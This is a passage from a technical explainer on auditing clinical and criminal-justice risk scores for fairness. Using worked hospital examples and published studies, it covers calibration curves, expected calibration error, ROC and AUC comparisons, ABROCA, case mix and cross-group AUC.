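A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Slopes below 1 are common in models that fit the random noise in their training data. Group D's slope is about 0.3, so its scores exaggerate the differences in risk between its members. The new intercept $a'$ describes the error at a predicted risk of 50%, where the logit is zero, so it has a different meaning from $a$ unless the slope is 1.

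In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) calculated calibration intercepts and slopes for a model that five New York hospitals use to refer patients to dietitians. They compared its predictions for nearly 50,000 patients with the dietitians' own assessments. The model separated malnourished from well-nourished patients about equally well among Black and white patients, but its calibration differed, with a slope of 1.43 and an intercept of −1.07 for Black patients and a slope of 1.29 and an intercept of −1.17 for white patients. The difference between the sexes was larger, with intercepts of −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men and almost identical slopes. The model therefore overestimated risk for both sexes, but at the same score a woman's odds of malnutrition were about half a man's.

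### Calibration curves

An intercept and a slope describe the errors with a straight line on the log-odds scale, but real errors may not follow one. In Group C, members who score 0.4 fall ill exactly 40% of the time. The errors are at 0.1 and 0.2, where one score is twice the other but the actual risks are almost the same. Yet the group's intercept of 0 and slope of about 0.8 suggest that its high scores are somewhat too high.

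A **calibration curve** shows the risk levels at which a model's predictions are wrong. The simplest version uses bins, and *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, which deals with hospital readmission, describes the usual method. The analyst sorts patients by score, divides them into ten equal-sized bins, and plots each bin's average predicted risk (horizontal axis) against its observed outcome frequency (vertical axis). Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal, underestimates above it, and overestimates below it. For a fairness audit, the analyst repeats this for each group and plots the curves together.

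The hospital's three scores give three points per group. Group A's points lie on the diagonal, and group B's are twice as high. Group D's points form a nearly flat line that crosses the diagonal at 0.2.

With real scores, the calibration plot depends on where the bins begin and end. People with quite different scores can share a bin, especially if most patients are at low risk and the highest bin has to cover a wide range. Röösli and colleagues used unequal bins for this reason. Instead of binning, analysts can use a smoothing method such as loess (local regression), which estimates the outcome frequency at each score from people with similar scores, giving the closest the most weight. Smoothing avoids sharp boundaries, but the analyst still has to decide how much to smooth. In the ADNEX validation study, both methods gave a curve almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated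 risk at nearly every level. Van Calster and colleagues also drew separate curves for women before and after menopause.

Estimating a calibration curve takes much more data than comparing the average predicted risk with the observed rate. One suggested minimum is 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it, and many minority groups in medical datasets are smaller than that.

### What one calibration number leaves out

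Audits that compare many models or groups often reduce the curve to one number. The most common is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). If bin $k$ of a group contains $n_k$ of its $n$ members, with mean predicted risk $\bar r_k$ and observed frequency $\bar y_k$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,|\bar r_k-\bar y_k|.$$

The integrated calibration index does the same with a smoothed curve and no bins. Here are the summary measures for the hospital's four groups:

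| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

ECE detects the errors in group D that cancel in the average, because it ignores their signs. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. Suppose a different model gave group A's members scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so that their predicted risks were twice their true risks. The ECE would be 0.19, the same as group B's, but the errors would have opposite effects. The hospital would offer the programme to 300 people in group A whose true risk was only 20%, whereas in group B it withholds the programme from 300 people whose true risk is 40%.

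A signed measure shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average, but positive and negative errors can offset each other. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) uses both signed and unsigned versions and warns that the signed one can mislead for this reason. The measure in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) is also a net figure, for the difference in outcomes between two groups at the same scores. An auditor who wants numbers should therefore report at least one signed and one unsigned measure for each group. These measures don't show at which scores the errors occur, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend curves with confidence intervals as the main tool. ECE also tends to be higher in small samples, which can make a smaller group look worse calibrated than a larger one.

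### One threshold, several standards

Calibration curves also show whether a threshold sets the same standard for everyone. Let

$$c_g(r)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,G=g)$$

be the height of group $g$'s curve at score $r$. If the curve rises with the score, flagging everyone with a score of at least $t$ amounts to flagging everyone whose true risk, given their score and group, is at least $c_g(t)$. The same nominal threshold then implies different true thresholds wherever the groups' curves differ.

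If the patterns in the hospital's three scores also hold for the scores in between, a threshold of 0.3 means a true risk of 30% in group A, 60% in group B and about 22.5% in group D. The hospital is then applying a different standard to each group, though nobody there chose to. For every three useful offers, it accepts up to seven needless ones in group A, two in group B and about ten in group D.

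In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) argue for reporting expected calibration error (ECE) for each group because, when it is low, a threshold on the score corresponds to a similar threshold on true risk in every group. Their standard model for identifying X-rays with no abnormality had different true and false positive rates for Black and white patients at a fixed threshold, but no significant difference in calibration error. The argument holds if the groups' calibration curves are close to accurate at the threshold, but a low ECE doesn't guarantee this. ECE is an average over everyone in a group, most of whom may have scores far from the threshold, so it can be low even when the error at the threshold is large. An auditor who knows the threshold should compare the heights of the curves there.

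This comparison also partly answers the objection that nobody can check for equal standards without trusting another model. In the North Carolina study, Simoiu and colleagues had to infer the police's search thresholds because officers don't record how likely they think a driver is to carry contraband. A prediction model's scores are recorded, so an auditor can count how many people just above and below the threshold had the outcome. The count is informative only if the records include outcomes for people the model didn't flag, and if treatment hasn't prevented some of the outcomes among those it did flag.

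Differences in implied thresholds can be large. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a validation study of two cardiovascular risk models, using data on two million British patients. The models' AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The Framingham model would have selected 206, because it overestimated risk, so a predicted risk of 20% meant a lower true risk. A single model can also misestimate risk differently in different groups. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* reports that PREVENT, a newer American set of equations for cardiovascular risk, overestimates risk in some Asian subgroups and underestimates it in Black patients. American guidelines on high blood pressure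 now use PREVENT to decide who qualifies for treatment, so they may lead doctors to overtreat some populations and undertreat others.

Using a miscalibrated model can be worse than treating everyone or treating no one, as with group D's offers at 0.3. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) cites a finding that the Framingham score was harmful in this sense at thresholds of about 20% and above. It also cites a proof that a model whose calibration curve lies on the diagonal can't do this kind of harm. The proof applies to any population, so if the curve lies on the diagonal for each group, the model can't harm any of those groups in this way.

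Different true thresholds can be fair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper on error rates, accepts that groups can have different interests at stake. For example, detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which would justify a higher threshold for Black defendants. The paper argues for calibration because, when thresholds already reflect such interests, miscalibrated scores shift them and "reliably" lead to unjustified differences in treatment. This seems right, because a hospital with a good reason to treat groups differently can choose two thresholds and defend them, but it can't do that for a difference that miscalibration creates without its knowledge.

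Correcting the scores may also require a new threshold. When Liou and colleagues recalibrated the malnutrition model, its predicted risks became much more accurate for both sexes and for Black and white patients. But the share of malnourished patients it flagged fell from 75% to 35%, because many scores that had been too high dropped below the threshold. Liou and colleagues expect a lower threshold would flag some of these patients again. Hospitals that recalibrate a model without reconsidering its threshold could leave more patients untreated than before.

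### Errors among people with the same score

A calibration curve still averages over people who have the same score but may have different true risks. Statisticians call a model strongly calibrated if its predicted risk matches the true risk for every combination of characteristics. No real model achieves this, but auditors can look for groups of people for whom the predictions are especially poor.

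In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for miscalibration by grouping patients who are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome. They form these "pockets" with one sample and test the model's average error in each pocket with another, so that chance patterns in the first sample aren't mistaken for miscalibration.

One test used synthetic data based on a commercial score that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. Modenesi and colleagues converted the score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses by matching predictions to average outcomes along the range of scores. The predictions were almost exactly right on average, at 1.35 illnesses per patient compared with 1.36 observed. But in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the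 sample, they were too low by 0.78 illnesses. In the four healthier pockets, they were too high by between 0.19 and 0.72. A calibration curve for the whole sample would probably have looked good, because the conversion had corrected the average at each score.

The pockets also helped to explain why the score underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.65 more than white patients'. 49% of Black patients, but only 33% of white patients, were in the pocket where the score was too low for everyone. Even within that pocket, the underestimate was 0.61 illnesses larger for Black patients. A comparison of group averages can't separate these two causes. Better predictions for very ill patients would help with the first, but not necessarily with the second.

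When a model's errors are concentrated in some groups of patients, correcting its overall average can make its predictions worse for others. In another of the tests, APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict mortality, predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did. Half of the patients were in a low-risk pocket where it predicted 5.4% and 2.4% died. In a moderate-risk pocket it was about right, with 5.7% predicted and 5.4% observed. If a hospital scaled every prediction down to correct the overall average, the prediction for the moderate-risk pocket would fall to about 4.2%, which is too low. Modenesi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory because they added it after looking at the outcomes.

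Another method tests for miscalibration without defining any groups in advance. The auditor uses part of the data to train other models to predict where the scores are wrong, then checks those predictions against the rest of the data. If they hold up, at least one subgroup has inaccurate scores, and a further analysis shows which characteristics contribute most. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied this method to leading skin cancer detection models because earlier fairness benchmarks in medical imaging had relied mainly on AUC. They found that the models separated melanomas from harmless moles well, but often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new datasets.

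## What does comparing ROC curves between groups add?

The skin cancer models could do well on AUC and still overestimate risk because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A well-calibrated model predicts the right risk on average at every score, but it can still separate cases from non-cases poorly. Drawing a ROC curve for each group lets an auditor check how well the model separates them in that group across all thresholds, which a single true positive rate can't show.

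### Tracing the curve

Start with a threshold above every score. The model flags nobody, so both rates are zero and the curve begins in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged case moves the curve up and each newly flagged healthy person moves it to the right, until the model flags everyone and the curve reaches the top right corner. The hospital's model gives only three scores, so each group's curve has just two points between the corners:

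| Flag everyone who scores at least | Group A: FPR | Group A: TPR | Group B: FPR | Group B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.8% | 42.1% | 6.5% | 42.1% |
| 0.2 | 44.4% | 73.7% | 35.5% | 73.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random scores give a diagonal line, and a better model's curve rises further above it. Group B's curve lies above group A's along its whole length, because the model reaches the same true positive rates for group B with lower false positive rates.

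To get the AUC, compare every case with every healthy person in the same group. Count one for each pair in which the case has the higher score and a half for each tie. Group A has 190 × 810 = 153,900 pairs. The case scores higher in 82,200 of them and ties in 46,500, so

$$\text{AUC}_A=\frac{82{,}200+\tfrac12\times46{,}500}{153{,}900}\approx0.685.$$

In group B, the case scores higher in 140,800 of 235,600 pairs and ties in 68,000, which gives an AUC of 0.742.

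The comparison is most useful for group C, whose error rates matched group A's at a threshold of 0.3. Its AUC is 0.633, so an auditor comparing ROC curves would have seen the problem before the hospital lowered the threshold. Group D's AUC is 0.558, not much better than guessing.

A ROC curve doesn't show which threshold produced each point. Even if two groups have identical curves, a hospital that applies one threshold to both can miss a larger share of cases in one group, because the threshold can fall at a different point on each curve. Auditors can show this difference by marking the threshold on both curves.

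### Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged

Group B's scores are half its true risks. Doubling them would correct every score but leave the AUC at 0.742, because doubling doesn't change anyone's rank. Any other correction that preserves the ranking would also leave the AUC unchanged. An auditor who relied on AUC would miss the error and rate group B as the best served of the hospital's four groups.

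Group B's higher AUC correctly reflects that its scores separate cases from healthy members better than group A's do. The halving does harm because the hospital compares each score with a fixed risk of 0.3. It would have done no harm if the hospital had instead reserved 200 places for group B and given them to the group's highest scorers.

### Equal areas and crossing curves

Two groups can have the same AUC but quite different ROC curves. Suppose the hospital also serves a group E, with the usual 1,000 members, 190 cases and spread of scores. Of the cases, 40 score 0.1, 86 score 0.2 and 64 score 0.4, compared with 50, 60 and 80 in group A. The two groups have exactly the same AUC. But at a threshold of 0.3 the model flags 34% of the cases in group E and 42% in group A, while at 0.15 it flags 79% in group E and 74% in group A. The curves cross, and the differences on either side of the crossing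 cancel out when the area under each curve is calculated.

Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed a measure in 2019 that doesn't let them cancel. The absolute between-ROC area, or **ABROCA**, is the area between the two curves, whichever is higher:

$$\text{ABROCA}=\int_0^1\big|\text{ROC}_a(t)-\text{ROC}_b(t)\big|\,dt,$$

where $\text{ROC}_g(t)$ is group $g$'s true positive rate when its false positive rate is $t$. For groups A and E it comes to 0.040, although the AUC difference is zero. If the curves don't cross, ABROCA equals the AUC difference, as it does for groups A and B (0.057).

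Many researchers who predict students' grades or dropout use ABROCA. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) treats a model with a lower value as fairer. But ABROCA is unsigned, so a value of 0.057 doesn't show which group has the worse curve. It also doesn't show where the curves differ, and *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) draws two different pairs of curves with similar values. A hospital that will only use thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 has little reason to care about a gap at other thresholds. For cases like this, Petersen and colleagues suggest partial AUCs, which cover only the relevant part of the curve.

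Chance is a bigger difficulty. Gaps between the two curves count as positive whichever curve is higher, so random variation makes ABROCA greater than zero in practically any sample. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups for which a model had the same true AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.

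With 100 people, 97.5% of the simulated ABROCA values were above about 0.03, so a researcher could report with apparent confidence that the curves differed when they didn't. The upward skew was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or when few people had the outcome, and both are common in real audits. In a sample of 500, the value of 0.040 between groups A and E would not be evidence of a real difference. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a significance test for ABROCA, but drawing both curves with confidence intervals seems more useful because readers can see where the curves cross and which group is worse off as a result.

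### Calibration and discriminative ability are separate properties

Petersen and colleagues argue that a fair risk score has similar "epistemic value" for every group, meaning that it is similarly helpful for predicting members' true risks. They think this requires both similar calibration and similar discriminative ability, because neither guarantees the other. They support this with two extreme models. The first gives everybody their group's base rate, so it is calibrated but uninformative. The second gives everyone with the outcome a score just above 0.5 and everyone without it a score just below 0.5. Its AUC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated, because all of the people who score 0.51 have the outcome, rather than 51% of them.

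The example still works, though Petersen and colleagues' description of the second model as maximally miscalibrated is too strong. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would be further from the true risk in a group with few cases.

Petersen and colleagues' own data suggest that, in practice, a well-calibrated model can still rank risk better in some groups than in others. They trained a model on a national health registry to predict who would receive a diagnosis of major depression, using mainly demographic information, and tested it on data from a cohort of about 240,000 people. Calibration was very good overall, and the less well calibrated groups tended to be small, but the AUC ranged from 0.6 in some groups to 0.75 in others. They had selected as many people without depression as with it, so the good calibration applies to a population in which half of the people have depression. The same scores would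 be far too high in the general population. The AUCs don't depend on the share of cases in this way.

A model can meet both requirements. Petersen and colleagues give an example of two groups with base rates of one third and two thirds, in which every score equals the person's true risk and the ROC curves are identical. But whether a model can do this depends on how risk is distributed in the two groups, which a developer can't choose.

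### Case mix

Suppose family doctors start referring only those members of group A who score at least 0.2, so the hospital sees 500 people instead of 1,000. The model hasn't changed and every score is still exactly right, but the AUC falls from 0.685 to 0.619. It falls because the hospital no longer sees the people who scored 0.1, who were the easiest to tell apart from the high-risk cases.

Statisticians attribute changes like this to **case mix**, the spread of true risk and of characteristics within a group. For a model whose scores equal people's true risks, the effect has a simple formula. Pick two people at random from a group, with risks $r$ and $r'$, where $r$ is the higher. The chance that the riskier one falls ill and the other doesn't is $r(1-r')$, and the chance of the reverse is $r'(1-r)$. The difference between these chances is $r-r'$, so the further apart people's risks are,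 the more often the model puts a pair in the right order. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{D}{4\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $D$ is the average gap in risk between two randomly chosen members and $\pi$ is the base rate. In group A, $D$ is 0.114 and $\pi$ is 0.19, which gives 0.685 again. In group B, the true risks of 20%, 40% and 80% are twice as far apart, and the formula gives 0.742. The difference in AUC between groups A and B would therefore remain after the hospital had corrected every score.

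Real data show the same effect, though not consistently. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of studies that tested cardiovascular risk models on new patients, found that the AUC tended to be higher where patients' ages and total cholesterol levels varied more. For women, the highest AUCs came from studies with the most varied patients, but there was no such trend for men. The AUC also fell, rather than rose, as HDL cholesterol levels became more varied.

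According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), whether case mix affects AUC or calibration depends on what the model predicts. A prognostic model uses causes to predict an effect, such as age and cholesterol to predict a future heart attack. If two clinics see patients of different ages, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both, an accurate model stays calibrated but its AUC changes.

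A diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack already under way from chest pain. If heart attacks are more common at one clinic but produce the same signs everywhere, the AUC stays the same. Calibration fails, because the same chest pain means a higher risk at that clinic.

Van Amsterdam simulates training a model in a screening programme, a general practice or a hospital and testing it in all three settings. In the diagnostic version, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients are ill, respectively, and a single measurement averages one standard deviation higher in ill people than in healthy people in every setting. The AUC is therefore about 0.76 in all three, but the predicted risks are correct only in the setting where the model was trained.

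Van Amsterdam then compared the original and later AUCs of 342 published cardiovascular models. The AUCs of prognostic models did vary more than those of diagnostic models, but this is weak support because only 11 of the models were diagnostic.

The argument about clinics also applies to groups of patients if they differ only in case mix. An AUC gap in a model like the hospital's, which predicts future illness, would then be weak evidence of a fault, and a calibration gap would be much stronger evidence. For a model that reads X-rays, the reverse would be true.

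### Separating case mix from a faulty model

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a benchmark for telling the two explanations apart. The **model-based c-statistic** ("c-statistic" is another name for the AUC when outcomes are yes-or-no) is the AUC a model would have in a group if its predicted risks there were all correct. An auditor can calculate it from the predicted risks alone. A difference between this benchmark and the observed AUC suggests that the model fits the group badly.

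The hospital's groups all have the same spread of scores, so the benchmark is 0.685 in each:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC if the scores were right | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Observed AUC | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.633 | 0.558 | 0.685 |

The benchmark shows that the scores in group B are wrong, because the observed AUC is suspiciously high when the true risks are more spread out than the scores. It misses the errors in group E's scores, which happen to leave the AUC unchanged, so it can't replace a calibration curve.

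An auditor can also apply the reweighting step that Pfohl and colleagues suggest to the AUC. For a measure $M$ and a group $a$, it gives the statistic

$$T_a=M(\text{group }a)-M(\text{population, weighted by }P(G=a\mid V)).$$

Here $V$ is what the auditor wants to hold constant, which can be people's characteristics, the outcome or the risk score. If $T_a$ is zero, differences in $V$ can account for the gap.

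The hospital can try this with $V$ as the score. Groups A and B have equal numbers of people at each score, so the weights change nothing, and each group's AUC is compared with the AUC of the two groups together, 0.710. $T$ is −0.025 for group A and 0.032 for group B. It isn't zero because a score of 0.2 corresponds to different risks in the two groups. Once the hospital has corrected group B's scores, each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and $T$ is zero for each group. The AUCs are still 0.685 and 0.742, but case mix now explains the whole difference.

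Pfohl and colleagues simulated their six kinds of difference between groups, training each model on 50,000 records and testing it on 20,000. Weighting by characteristics removed the gaps in AUC and other measures only when the same characteristics carried the same risk in every group, or when characteristics nearly determined a person's group. Weighting by outcome worked only when the condition produced the same signs in every group and the model didn't use group membership. When the same characteristics carried different risks, adding group membership to the model's inputs corrected its calibration in each group and didn't lower the AUC. The true positive rate and the true negative rate often moved in opposite directions, so an auditor who checked only one of them could have mistaken the improvement for a decline.

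They also tried the method on Californian census records, where nobody knows the true causal structure. For a model predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, differences in characteristics explained a fair amount of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. For a model predicting whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, the differences in performance mostly remained after weighting, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. An auditor would have good reason to investigate the insurance model further.

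None of these checks can distinguish a group whose members really have similar risks from one about which the hospital has recorded too little information. In the group whose members all score 0.19, for example, the observed AUC and the benchmark are both 0.5, and $T$ is zero when the auditor weights by score. Petersen and colleagues would still object that the model does not help this group, and they suggest collecting more and better data where a model performs poorly. That seems the right response to an unexplained low AUC, even when case mix could account for it.

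### Why the overall AUC is not an average

The AUC for a whole population is not generally a weighted average of the AUCs within its groups. Statisticians call measures that do average in this way **collapsible**, and the false positive rate is one of them. At a threshold of 0.3, the false positive rate for groups A and B together is 11.2%, which is the average of 14.8% and 6.5%, weighted by the number of healthy people in each group.

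The AUC isn't collapsible. As *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out, it is defined on pairs of people and has no value for a single person, so an auditor can't add up individual results and divide them by group. A combined population also contains pairs that neither group has by itself:

| | AUC within group A | AUC within group B | AUC for both together |
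|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.710 |
| Corrected scores | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.746 |

With the corrected scores, the overall AUC is higher than the AUC in either group. In 52% of the pairs, a case from one group is matched with a healthy person from the other, and correcting group B's scores reorders many of those pairs without changing any order within a group. A developer who reports only that the overall AUC rose from 0.710 to 0.746 might give the impression that the model had become better at distinguishing cases from healthy people in group B, when all of the improvement came from comparisons between the groups.

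## Why compare risk ranking across groups as well as within them?

How people rank against those in other groups matters most when there are too few places for everyone. Suppose the hospital has 700 places in its prevention programme for groups A and B together, and gives them to the highest scorers instead of using a threshold. The 400 people who score 0.4, 200 from each group, get places first. A lottery then gives the other 300 places to half of the 600 people who score 0.2, so each group gets 350 places on average.

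If the hospital corrected group B's scores, the 200 members of group B with a true risk of 80% would come first on the list. The 500 people with a true risk of 40% would come next, 300 from group B and 200 from group A.

| 700 places | Places for group A | Places for group B | Cases reached in A | Cases reached in B | All cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 350 | 350 | 110 | 220 | 330 |
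| Corrected scores | 200 | 500 | 80 | 280 | 360 |

With the original list, 30 people who will fall ill lose their chance of prevention, even though the list looks even-handed. Comparing ROC curves wouldn't reveal this, because each group's AUC is the same for both lists.

### Pairs from different groups

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) starts from the observation that people often use scores to set priorities. Cities, for example, use them to decide which water pipes or buildings to inspect first. Kallus and Zhou propose the **cross-group AUC**, or **xAUC**, which is the chance that a random case from one group outscores a random non-case from another:

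$$\text{xAUC}(a,b)=P(R_i>R_j\mid Y_i=1,\,G_i=a,\,Y_j=0,\,G_j=b).$$

As with the ordinary AUC, a tie counts as half. The xAUC is also the area under the curve that plots group $a$'s true positive rate against group $b$'s false positive rate at each threshold. Two groups have two xAUCs, one with each group supplying the positive cases, and the difference between them is the xAUC gap.

With the hospital's original scores, a case from group B outranks a healthy person from group A with probability 0.685, which is also the AUC within group A. A case from group A outranks a healthy person from group B with probability 0.742, which is also the AUC within group B. These values match because the cases in both groups have the same distribution of scores in this example, so only the healthy person's group affects the result.

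Kallus and Zhou show that the overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group figures:

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_a\sum_b P(G=a\mid Y=1)\,P(G=b\mid Y=0)\,\text{xAUC}(a,b),$$

where $\text{xAUC}(a,a)$ is the AUC within group $a$. This explains why the hospital's overall AUC rose from 0.710 to 0.746 when it corrected group B's scores. There are 815,100 pairs of a case and a healthy person. Counting ties as half, the correction put 65,700 more pairs in the right order where the case was from group B and the healthy person from group A. It put 36,200 fewer in the right order where the case was from group A and the healthy person from group B. The net gain of 29,500 is 3.6% of all pairs.

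The xAUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) points out that an auditor needs to know how the two groups' ranked lists merge into one, but not the scores themselves. Doubling only group B's scores moves its members up the merged list, which changes the xAUC.

### Gaps in four datasets

Kallus and Zhou trained logistic regression models on 70% of each of four public datasets, tested them on the remaining 30%, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. One dataset covers 6,167 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For this dataset, the positive outcome was going two years without reoffending, so a high score meant that a defendant was probably safe to release. The negative outcome was violent reoffending.

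| Positive outcome | First group | Second group | AUC within first | AUC within second | Positive in first outranks negative in second | Positive in second outranks negative in first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reoffending | Black | White | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| Heart disease within ten years (Framingham) | Men | Women | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 |
| Repaying credit (Germany) | Under 25 | 25 and over | 0.726 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.802 |
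| Earning over $50,000 | Black | White | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.865 | 0.944 |

The recidivism model is slightly better for Black defendants when judged by within-group AUCs, and COMPAS's developer had used this kind of comparison to defend its tool. Across groups, however, the model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently only 60% of the time. It ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who reoffended violently 81% of the time. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A second algorithm, designed to rank pairs correctly, produced almost the same gap.

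To see which defendants accounted for the gap, Kallus and Zhou also compared each racial group with defendants of all races. The model ranked a random non-reoffender as safer than a Black violent reoffender 77% of the time, but safer than a white one only 64% of the time. The difference was smaller among non-reoffenders, where the model ranked a random violent reoffender as riskier than a Black non-reoffender 70% of the time and riskier than a white one 78% of the time. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the misranking mainly made risky white defendants look too safe. They also made the comparison for each individual and found 15 white reoffenders whom the model ranked as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend. An auditor could check those 15 records for information that the model lacked.

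In the Framingham data, the model ranked risk equally well within each sex. But in pairs of a woman who developed heart disease and a man who didn't, it ranked the woman lower 26% of the time. When the man developed heart disease and the woman didn't, it ranked the man lower 20% of the time. If a clinic saw equal numbers of both kinds of pair and offered preventive care to the highest scorers, more women than men would lose a place to someone of the other sex who didn't need it. The gap in the German credit data looks larger, but it could easily be due to chance, since the data cover only 1,000 people and the standard errors are three to five points.

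The recidivism model was well calibrated for both groups. If its scores were about right, where did the gap come from?

### A large gap with correct scores

Once the hospital's scores for group B are corrected to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, every score equals the person's true risk, but the gap in ranking across groups grows from 0.057 to 0.464. A case from group B now outranks a healthy person from group A with probability 0.899, while the probability that a case from group A outranks a healthy person from group B falls to 0.435.

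A person in group A who will fall ill therefore ranks below, more often than above, a person in group B who will stay healthy. When the hospital ranked people, it couldn't have known who would stay healthy. All 620 people in group B who stayed healthy had a true risk of at least 20%, and 220 of them had a risk of at least 40%, so the ranking seems unfair only in hindsight.

The gap has little to do with errors here. Group B simply has more illness, so accurate scores put its members higher on the list, whether or not they turn out to be cases. Kallus and Zhou give a formula that makes this easier to see. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution among the cases and among the non-cases of each group, all with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\mu_{a1}$ be the mean score of group $a$'s cases and $\mu_{a0}$ that of its non-cases. Then

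$$\text{xAUC}(a,b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{a1}-\mu_{b0}}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It follows that $\text{xAUC}(a,b)$ is larger than $\text{xAUC}(b,a)$ exactly when $\mu_{a1}+\mu_{a0}$ is larger than $\mu_{b1}+\mu_{b0}$. Under these assumptions, the sign of the gap only shows which group has higher scores.

Police in Broward County rearrested Black defendants for violent offences more often than white defendants, so a calibrated score would produce a gap in the direction that Kallus and Zhou found. Heart disease is also more common in middle-aged men than in middle-aged women. Kallus and Zhou don't estimate how much of either gap the base rates explain. They acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling the gap unfair assumes that a random innocent person from each group should face a similar risk of misranking. People who think fairness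 requires equal standards rather than an equal share of the mistakes have no reason to accept that assumption.

An auditor who aims for a small gap can therefore make things worse. *FairPOT* (2025), which proposes a way to adjust scores, counts a model as fair if the absolute xAUC gap is within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the hospital's original scores would pass and its corrected scores would fail, although the hospital reaches 30 more cases with the corrected ones.

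Kallus and Zhou tried removing the gap from the recidivism scores by applying an increasing function to Black defendants' scores, which kept the order within the group. This brought the two cross-group figures to 0.724 and 0.716, while the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the function would turn a 50% chance of not reoffending into 59%, so a judge could no longer read the scores as probabilities. They use the adjustment to illustrate the distortion required, and doubt that it is an appropriate way to make risk scores fair.

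### When a gap does indicate a problem

A serious fault in the model can also cause a gap. Suppose the hospital serves a group F, whose 1,000 members have the same true risks as group A: 500 have a risk of 10%, 300 a risk of 20% and 200 a risk of 40%. The model halves all of group F's risks, giving scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. If groups A and F share 700 places, ranking by score gives group A 500 places and group F 200. The 300 people in group F with a risk of 20% get no places, although everyone in group A with the same risk gets one.

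The two groups have the same AUC, but the xAUC gap is 0.515.

A third cause is that the hospital knows less about one group, such as the one whose members all score 0.19. If that group competed with group A for 500 places, group A would get all of them, because 500 of its members score 0.2 or more. The hospital would reach 140 of the 190 cases in group A and none of the 190 in the other group.

The table compares group A with each of these groups:

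| Other group | Its case outranks a healthy person in A | A's case outranks its healthy person | AUC within it | Its O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, original scores | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 2 |
| B, corrected scores | 0.899 | 0.435 | 0.742 | 1 |
| F, halved scores | 0.384 | 0.899 | 0.685 | 2 |
| Everyone scores 0.19 | 0.556 | 0.737 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gap is almost as large for group B's correct scores as for group F's halved ones, so an auditor can't tell from its size whether anything is wrong. The last two columns are more useful for diagnosis. Group F's ratio of observed to expected cases shows that its scores are too low, and the AUC of 0.5 shows that the model can't distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk members of the last group. The xAUC shows which group is at a disadvantage when the groups are ranked together, and the other measures help to explain why.

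### One figure per group

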